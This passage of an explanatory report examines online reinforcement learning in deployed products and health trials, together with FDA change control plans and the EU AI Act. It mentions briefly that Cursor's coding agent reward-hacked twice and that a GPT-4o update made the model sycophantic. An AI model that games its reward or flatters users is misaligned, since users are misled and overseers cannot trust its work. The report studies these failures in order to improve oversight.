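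The Decision Service also recorded enough data to rerun its learning exactly. This helped engineers trace a poor MSN model to a software bug that had given it the wrong range of predictions. Because the system saved the probability of every choice, it could estimate how other policies would have performed and compare them with the one in use. Agarwal and colleagues proposed using such estimates to withdraw a bad policy automatically. Several of their customers planned to add alerts, but none had yet done so.

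### How do these products compare with the health trials?

Cursor tests each version before release, whereas the trials relied on fixed limits on the probability of sending a message. Such limits work when there are only two actions and both are fairly harmless. Nobody could set similar limits for everything a coding agent might write, so Cursor has to test a sample of the agent's behaviour. Composer 2 also has about a trillion weights, compared with 15 in Oralytics, and staff could not tell from reading them what a new version had learned.

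Oralytics made 11,060 decisions in its whole trial, while Tab received that many requests about every two and a half seconds. A company with so much data can quickly detect small changes in anything it measures, whereas the Oralytics team could not have detected even a large loss in the effect of its evening prompts. But a fault can also reach far more people before anyone corrects it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the faulty update.

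Users of a commercial product may not know that they are part of an experiment, whereas people who join a clinical trial are told about it, agree to take part and can leave. Jackson and colleagues do not describe what Cursor told its users about the training or whether they could refuse. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It planned to let users volunteer to test some later versions before release.

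Outsiders also have much less information about commercial products than about the health trials. The trial teams had to register their designs in advance, and they published the dates of their technical faults and the number of people affected. Cursor chose what to report about Composer, and gave neither dates nor numbers of users for the two cases of reward hacking. OpenAI published a detailed timeline, but no measurements of how sycophantic the model had become. The accounts of the health trials also come mostly from the people who ran them, but other researchers can compare those accounts with the registered protocols.

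## What do regulators require of a system that changes itself?

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours because no outside body has to approve it. But in the United States, makers of medical devices must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. They could not do that for every weekly update. Since December 2022, however, US law has let a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

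### How a change control plan works

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It is not binding, and manufacturers can instead apply for each change separately. But the FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

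A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes and the performance the manufacturer expects after each one. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new model must produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. If it passes, the maker can release it, update the labelling and record the change. If the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, the maker would need a new application to advertise this, because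 the plan did not say how to test such predictions.

Even a small departure from the plan can require a new application. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but must apply again because it has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one it had specified.

### Automatic, local and frequent updates

The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether each change will be automatic or involve people, and whether all devices will change in the same way or adapt to particular hospitals or patients. Oralytics, with one shared model, would be an example of uniform change, and MiWaves, with its individual adjustments, would be an example of adaptation.

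Manufacturers should also state how often they expect to update the device, from once a year or less to "continuously as the device adapts to new data during its use" in the FDA's range. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the reissued guidance still covers all three points.

The FDA promises only to "consider" plans with automatic changes, which it regards as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and recommends that they discuss such plans with its staff before applying. At a January 2025 webinar, FDA official Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning AI.

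The guidance is therefore another exception to the claim that deployment frameworks assume a fixed model, but none of its six examples involves online learning. All are hypothetical, and in each one the manufacturer tests a change before releasing it.

No authorised device is publicly known to learn continuously in the way Oralytics did. The iLet, an insulin pump system that the FDA cleared in 2023, comes closest. It starts from the user's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses to their glucose readings, but it does not vary doses at random to find out which work best.

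### A weekly update under a plan

Suppose a company turned Oralytics into a product, claimed that it treated gum disease and kept the Sunday updates. The claim would make the software a medical device. The company might write a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company could write | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Every Sunday, software re-estimates the model's 15 weights from new data. The probability of a prompt stays between 0.2 and 0.8. | Nobody knows the future weights |
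| Modification protocol | Each new policy must pass a test on data that the algorithm has not used | A prompt is not a diagnosis that can be right or wrong |
| Impact assessment | Simulations show the effects of a year of updates | The results depend on assumptions about how people respond |

Under the plan, some technical faults would also become legal problems. The FDA lists failures in data management or retraining as possible departures from a plan. If a fault like the blank schedules in Oralytics caused the algorithm to learn from prompts that nobody received, it might both worsen the algorithm's policy and put the company in breach of its plan.

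The FDA also recommends that manufacturers update a device's labelling to describe its current performance and the changes they have made. For a product that changes every Sunday, that could mean 52 revisions a year. Many devices also need a new identifying code for each new version, so the company would have to decide, as it would under CONSORT-AI, whether a new policy counts as a new version.

### What test would each update face?

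The FDA expects manufacturers to test every planned change against criteria set in advance, using data held out of training. If a change fails the test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, unless something else turns out to have caused the failure. For Oralytics, a failed update would mean keeping the previous policy for another week.

Manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. Comparing it with the original would help catch a slow decline that can go unnoticed when releases are frequent.

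Most of the FDA's examples concern software that detects something, so the tests compare the output with the patient's true condition, using measures such as sensitivity. If an update made the Oralytics product's policy send more prompts in some situation, the company would instead have to check that prompts helped in that situation.

The company could set up a test group in which each person has a 50% chance of receiving a prompt at each decision, and keep that group's data out of the algorithm. If a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing, and the unexplained variation is 62 seconds as in the pilot, the company would need about 615 test decisions for the benefit to be twice its standard error. With 14 decisions per person per week, 44 people could supply them in a week. If a prompt added only two seconds, that would take about 1,100 people.

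A company with tens of thousands of customers could manage this, but the Oralytics trial, with about 25 people enrolled at any one time, could not have. The company would also need new test data regularly. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid bias if they reuse test data, and how they will keep their data representative of current patients.

Weekly testing also produces more errors than occasional testing. If the test wrongly failed 5% of sound updates, it would block two or three a year, which would do little harm. But each test would also be a new chance for a bad update to pass.

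Even a good test would measure only how people responded to prompts under earlier policies, not whether they would tire of the new policy after two months. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices after release, and asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

Software could run a much simpler test in seconds, checking only that the probabilities stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. Passing that test would show only that the policy stayed within its limits, but the FDA wants evidence that a changed device is still effective as well as safe.

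### Is it enough to approve the learning rule?

Some lawyers think that change control plans already solve the problem. The National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) argues that the FDA could not review every change that self-modifying software makes, and will instead review the objectives people set to guide those changes. On this reading, the FDA could approve the Oralytics learning rule and its limits once, and that approval would cover every later policy.

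The FDA's advice on boundaries and continuous updates supports this reading. But the agency also wants plans to list a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test, and reviewing the objectives would not replace those tests.

Whether a learning rule is specific enough depends on what the plan has to specify. "Re-estimate 15 weights with this formula" describes a procedure exactly but leaves much of what patients will receive undetermined. If the probability of sending a prompt can range from 0.2 to 0.8, one policy might send someone about three prompts a week and another about eleven.

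The law firm Ropes & Gray was more doubtful when the guidance came out. It said it was unclear how many changes a plan could include, and of what types, although it expected experience to settle this. It also warned that different companies could get inconsistent advice in private discussions with FDA staff, and that preparing a plan might not make updates any faster.

The approach could work for a product like Oralytics. Before release, the company could run a trial in which some people receive prompts on 20% of occasions and others on 80%. If both groups did well, the company would have good reason to think that most policies between those limits were safe. The trial would not cover every pattern of prompts, such as sending nearly all of them in the evening. For a chatbot, nobody could test the extremes of everything it might say.

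It is also unclear whether the learning itself counts as research, because the device experiments with what patients receive. At the FDA webinar, a member of an ethics board asked whether studies under an authorised plan would need the agency's permission for an investigational device. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA replied that it would depend on the device and the data. He expected that most such studies would not pose a significant risk, so they would need an ethics board's review but not the FDA's permission. He also thought that a change risky enough to need that permission would probably be unsuitable for a plan.

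### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* lists the complications of continuous learning in deployed devices among the paper's points on monitoring.

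Many online RL systems would fall outside the paper's subject, generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the paper defines generative AI as models that imitate the characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content. The Oralytics algorithm would not meet this definition because it only decided whether to send a prompt. The definition would apply if a language model wrote the prompts and learned from people's responses.

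Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This approach could matter for any learning device, and it would suit online RL because much of the evidence about a policy appears only once people are using it. But it would protect patients only if monitoring could detect harm quickly, which would be difficult for a product with as few users as the Oralytics trial.

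RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that more than 500 comments gave widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A fixed version of an app and a version that keeps learning could receive the same rating on those two measures.

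The FDA has not yet issued rules based on the discussion. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) refers directly to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. High-risk systems include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do.

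Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements.

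This resembles a change control plan and leaves the same question open. The company behind Oralytics could describe its learning rule and limits in advance but could not know how well each future policy would perform. The article does not state whether a minimum level of performance would be enough, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed questions about test data and acceptance criteria.

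Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. An example is the loop between patrols and arrest records in predictive policing.

Article 15(4) is harder to apply to phone prompts. Developers of an online RL system cannot remove the feedback loop without stopping the learning. People may also tire of prompts even if the policy was unbiased when it sent them. Random choices and accurate records of action-selection probabilities would help developers measure such effects, but the article mentions neither and sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

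Neither article applies yet, so there is no record yet of how authorities interpret them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also largely exempts systems released before its high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. In early 2027, a company could release a hiring system that keeps learning, then argue that its weekly updates leave the design unchanged.

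### Which learning systems fall outside these rules?

The FDA's rules and the EU AI Act both depend mainly on what a system is for. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA does not treat a technology as a medical device merely because it includes AI. Similarly, continued learning alone does not make a system high-risk under the EU AI Act.

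| System | US medical device rules | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| App that claims to treat gum disease | Apply | Apply if the device needs an outside assessment |
| App that only encourages regular brushing | Generally do not apply | Generally do not apply |
| University trial of prompts | An ethics board's approval may be enough if the risk is low | Do not apply if the system is solely for research |
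| System that ranks job applicants | Do not apply | Apply |
| Coding agent such as Composer | Do not apply | Do not apply |

The two brushing apps could run identical software. US law does not treat software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, and the FDA generally does not enforce device rules against other low-risk wellness products. A company could therefore avoid writing a change control plan by making a more modest claim about its app, even though the app's policy would still change every Sunday.

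Research has its own safeguards, including ethics boards and fixed trial protocols. A board reviews a study's plan before the study starts and may ask for reports later, but it would not normally examine each new policy the system learns. The EU's exemption is narrower for companies than for universities. It covers systems that exist only for scientific research, and a separate exemption for product development does not cover tests on people in real conditions.

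Commercial systems that choose news stories or write code do not need approval from a regulator or an ethics board, however often they update. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a chatbot must generally make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, but does not have to tell them that the model has changed since their last conversation.

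## Is online learning worth these problems, or would periodic offline retraining do?

A company that turned Oralytics into a product could avoid many of these difficulties by freezing the policy for three months while collecting data, then retraining the model offline and having people check the result before release. Each version would be a fixed model with one name, one set of test results and one approval, so existing frameworks would apply to it. Staff could see how people respond to a constant treatment. One participant's results would no longer change what the others received, which would simplify the statistics.

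Freezing the policy between releases would leave several of these problems unsolved. To get useful data for retraining, the company would still have to send some prompts at random and record the probabilities it used. People could still tire of prompts, and a shared policy could still harm a minority of them. Testing before release could miss a bad reward, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The main advantage of periodic retraining is that somebody has time to examine each policy before anyone receives it.

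### What a frozen policy gives up

Gazi and colleagues identify two conditions that make RL hard to use with people. The system has few interactions to learn from, and the world changes so much that designers must revise the algorithm for its next deployment. These changes are a reason to keep learning during deployment, but the shortage of data limits what any algorithm can learn, however often it updates.

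In the earlier example of people tiring of evening prompts, the Oralytics team would have needed about 6,900 evenings of data to detect the change. With 25 people enrolled at a time, collecting that data would take about 39 weeks, even if the change affected everybody at once. Updating the algorithm every Sunday instead of every three months would help little. It could start adjusting its probabilities before the evidence was conclusive, but many of the early adjustments would respond to noise.

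A product with 10,000 users would collect that much data in one night. A three-month wait would leave people with an outdated policy long after the company could have improved it. On the MSN homepage, even a day's delay meant many fewer clicks.

Freezing the policy also limits how well it can suit individuals. Someone who uses an app for ten weeks may leave before the policy is retrained on their data. A frozen policy can still treat people differently if its inputs include their recent behaviour. For example, a team might learn from earlier participants that anyone who ignores five prompts in a row should receive half as many. But this fixed rule could not adapt to a kind of response that the earlier participants never showed.

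Retraining is least reliable when earlier data are scarce. The first Oralytics policy was based partly on data from a pilot with nine participants. If the team had frozen that policy for the whole trial, an error in its estimates would have affected all 79 participants.

Even a large amount of old data may not suit the next deployment. Xu and colleagues note that successive HeartSteps studies asked participants overlapping questions with different wording and answer scales. Researchers therefore cannot simply combine the answers and train a new model on them.

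### How HeartSteps combined the two approaches

Gazi and colleagues describe RL in practice as a cycle in which an algorithm learns online during a deployment, researchers analyse the data offline, and the team deploys a revised algorithm. HeartSteps has had four deployments, and researchers are preparing a fifth.

The first deployment did not use online learning. The app sent activity suggestions at random, with probability 0.6, to sedentary adults in the US Midwest. Researchers used the results to choose the next algorithm's inputs, set its prior and build simulators. The second deployment was for people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest, so the team could not assume these participants would respond the same way.

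The second algorithm combined offline and online learning. Researchers used the first deployment's data to estimate how a suggestion would affect a person's later activity, and kept that estimate fixed for all participants. The algorithm learned each participant's immediate response online. The shared estimate ignored differences between people, but a single participant's data would have been too noisy to estimate later effects reliably. Limits on the algorithm's probabilities kept the data useful for designing the next deployment.

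Between deployments, the team also removed ineffective suggestions, added sensors and changed the reward. A nightly update could not have made these changes, because the algorithm could only choose among the actions it already had. A long-running online system therefore still needs periodic offline work, and in practice its designers must choose whether the policy should also change between rounds of offline work.

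### What have the health trials compared?

Three separate questions matter in judging these trials:

- Did the messages or the app help people?
- Did the algorithm learn?
- Did online learning work better than a good fixed policy?

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a trial of text messages for people with type 2 diabetes. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their medicine, and an algorithm used these records to choose the style and content of each day's text.

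In the DIAMANTE trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues tested messages about walking (*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the StayWell trial, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues tested daily mental health tips (*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, 2025).

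PEARL, the largest and newest of these trials, tested daily exercise messages on Fitbit users who averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Google researchers and their colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*.

| Trial | Participants and length | Alternatives to RL | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 60 people, six months | No personalised texts | Medication adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with RL, after adjustment |
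| DIAMANTE | 168 people, 24 weeks | Random messages, or a weekly mood question | Daily steps rose 19% with RL, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with the mood question |
| StayWell | 1,121 people, 60 days | Random tips, or mood questions alone | Depression scores fell 27% with RL, 23% with random tips and 24% with mood questions; the differences were not statistically significant |
| PEARL | 7,711 people, 60 days | A fixed rule, random messages, or no messages | In the second month, the RL group gained 210 more daily steps than the group without messages and 135 more than the fixed-rule group; only the first difference was statistically significant |
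| Oralytics | 79 people, 70 days each | None | No comparison between groups |
| MiWaves | 122 people, 30 days each | None | No comparison between groups |

### Did the messages help?

REINFORCE is evidence that the messages helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Patients took 74.3% of their doses with the RL messages and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. The difference rose to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval, 1.7 to 27.1) after the researchers adjusted for the trial's design and for differences between the groups at the start.

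PEARL provides stronger evidence of a modest benefit, although the researchers registered the trial only after it had taken place. They also included 7,711 of the 13,463 enrolled people in their analysis, leaving out those who did not meet the entry criteria or had too little step data.

StayWell shows why a comparison group matters. Depression scores fell by about a quarter in all three groups, including the one that received no tips. If the researchers had enrolled only the RL group, they might have credited the algorithm with an improvement that would have happened anyway. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors* has no comparison group and evaluates an RL messaging programme in rural India by comparing participants before and after it.

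Oralytics and MiWaves randomised individual prompts, so researchers can estimate whether a prompt helped at the moment the app sent it. But neither trial had a group without the app, so researchers cannot directly tell whether the whole programme improved brushing or reduced cannabis use. The Oralytics team planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

### Did the algorithm learn?

A change in an algorithm's choices is only weak evidence of learning. The REINFORCE algorithm initially favoured messages about the harm of missing medication, then moved towards messages about the benefits of taking it. By the end, the types of message it sent explained more than 40% of the daily variation in adherence.

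Lauffenburger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithm had learned to send more effective messages. Another explanation is possible because one of the algorithm's inputs was whether the patient had already taken that day's medicine. If it tended to send a certain message to patients who had, that message would be associated with good adherence even if it had no effect.

In StayWell, the algorithm seems to have learned very little about individuals. It used a separate model for each person and chose among seven options, including sending no tip. People in the random group received each option about eight times on average, and nobody received the same option more than 18 times. The maximum was also 18 in the RL group. If the algorithm had found a clear favourite for somebody, it should have chosen that option much more often over 60 days.

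Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that the individual models may have needed more data, and that pooling might have worked better. They also excluded 97 people from the RL group because a coding error had kept those people from receiving the intended messages. The trial is therefore a poor test of what a well-designed online algorithm could do.

The best evidence of learning still comes from the simulated reruns of HeartSteps and Oralytics. These reruns suggest that the algorithms learned something in some situations, but do not show that people were better off than they would have been under a fixed policy.

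### Did online learning beat a good fixed policy?

None of these trials settles this question. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much personalisation added in REINFORCE, because no group received the same texts without personalisation.

In DIAMANTE, steps increased by 19% in the RL group and 1.6% in the group sent random messages, but the comparison favoured the algorithm. The random group often received no message because "no message" was one of the options, and the RL group received about 18% more messages on average. A simple rule that sent every message every day might have done just as well.

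The RL group also started lower, at an estimated 3,197 steps a day compared with 3,698 for the random group. After 24 weeks, the estimates were 3,803 and 3,757, a difference of 46 steps. The initial gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so some of the RL group's gain may have been a return to normal activity. Among people recruited online, who made up most of the sample, Aguilera and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' rates of improvement.

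PEARL comes closest to answering the question because it compared RL with a fixed rule for choosing messages. At the start, participants answered a survey about what made exercise difficult, and the rule sent them more messages about their biggest obstacles. In the first month, daily steps rose by 238 more in the RL group than in the fixed-rule group. In the second month, the trial's main test, the difference was 135 steps (95% confidence interval about −25 to +295).

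The fixed rule was a weak baseline because it did no better than choosing messages at random. It sent many messages about using the participants' surroundings to exercise, and this type of message received the worst ratings. Some of these messages assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby. The rule could not adjust to the ratings, but a team that retrained its policy after a month could have sent fewer of these messages.

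PEARL's way of updating its RL policy was also close to periodic retraining. Every week, the software retrained its model on all the data so far and tested it on held-out data before using it. If the RL policy's advantage over the fixed rule was real, it supports frequent retraining with checks at least as much as the unchecked updates in Oralytics. The model's most influential inputs were people's earlier step patterns, weight and age, which a frozen policy could also use.

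A direct test would start three groups with the same policy. One group would keep it, another would receive a retrained and reviewed version every month, and the third would use a policy that updated itself. Judging by the uncertainty in PEARL, researchers would need about 5,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 135 steps. The difference between monthly retraining and online learning might well be smaller, and detecting it would require a larger trial.

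Trials in preparation may help answer the other questions. *MoveMentor* is the protocol for a randomised trial of a digital exercise assistant that uses a contextual bandit. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned 36-week trial with 150 heart patients, about 75 of whom will receive RL-based personalisation for much of that time. ADAPT would be far too small to detect a difference like the one in PEARL's second month.

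### When is each approach the better choice?

Without a direct test, a team has to judge by its own circumstances.

| Consideration | Retrain between releases if | Learn online if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A bad policy could cause serious or lasting harm | Errors are minor, and fixed limits can prevent anything worse |
| Speed of change | People's responses stay similar from one review to the next | The best action changes before a review could finish |
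| Amount of data | Earlier data cover the people and actions well, or new data arrive slowly | Earlier data are a poor guide, and new data arrive quickly |
| Supervision | Experts can review each version, but nobody can monitor the system every day | Staff can respond to faults before the next update, and the system has fallback methods |

These considerations can conflict in drug dosing. A wrong dose can be dangerous, which favours retraining and review, but a fixed dose that does not suit the patient can be dangerous too. One compromise is to adapt without random experiments, as the iLet insulin pump does. The case for online learning is much clearer for a news homepage, because data arrive quickly, stories soon go out of date and a poor choice usually loses only a click.

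Cursor's coding agent also collects data quickly, but its mistakes can be serious and may stay hidden for months. That is a good reason to test each version before release, as Cursor does. Waiting longer than five hours before each release would give the company more time to find problems, and its users' needs probably don't change fast enough for a day's delay to matter much.

For Oralytics, the choice was closer. Errors did little harm and the team had little earlier data, which favoured online learning, but new data arrived slowly. The completed trial has since provided usable data on 72 people's responses to prompts. A team could now train a fixed policy on those data and test it against one that keeps learning.
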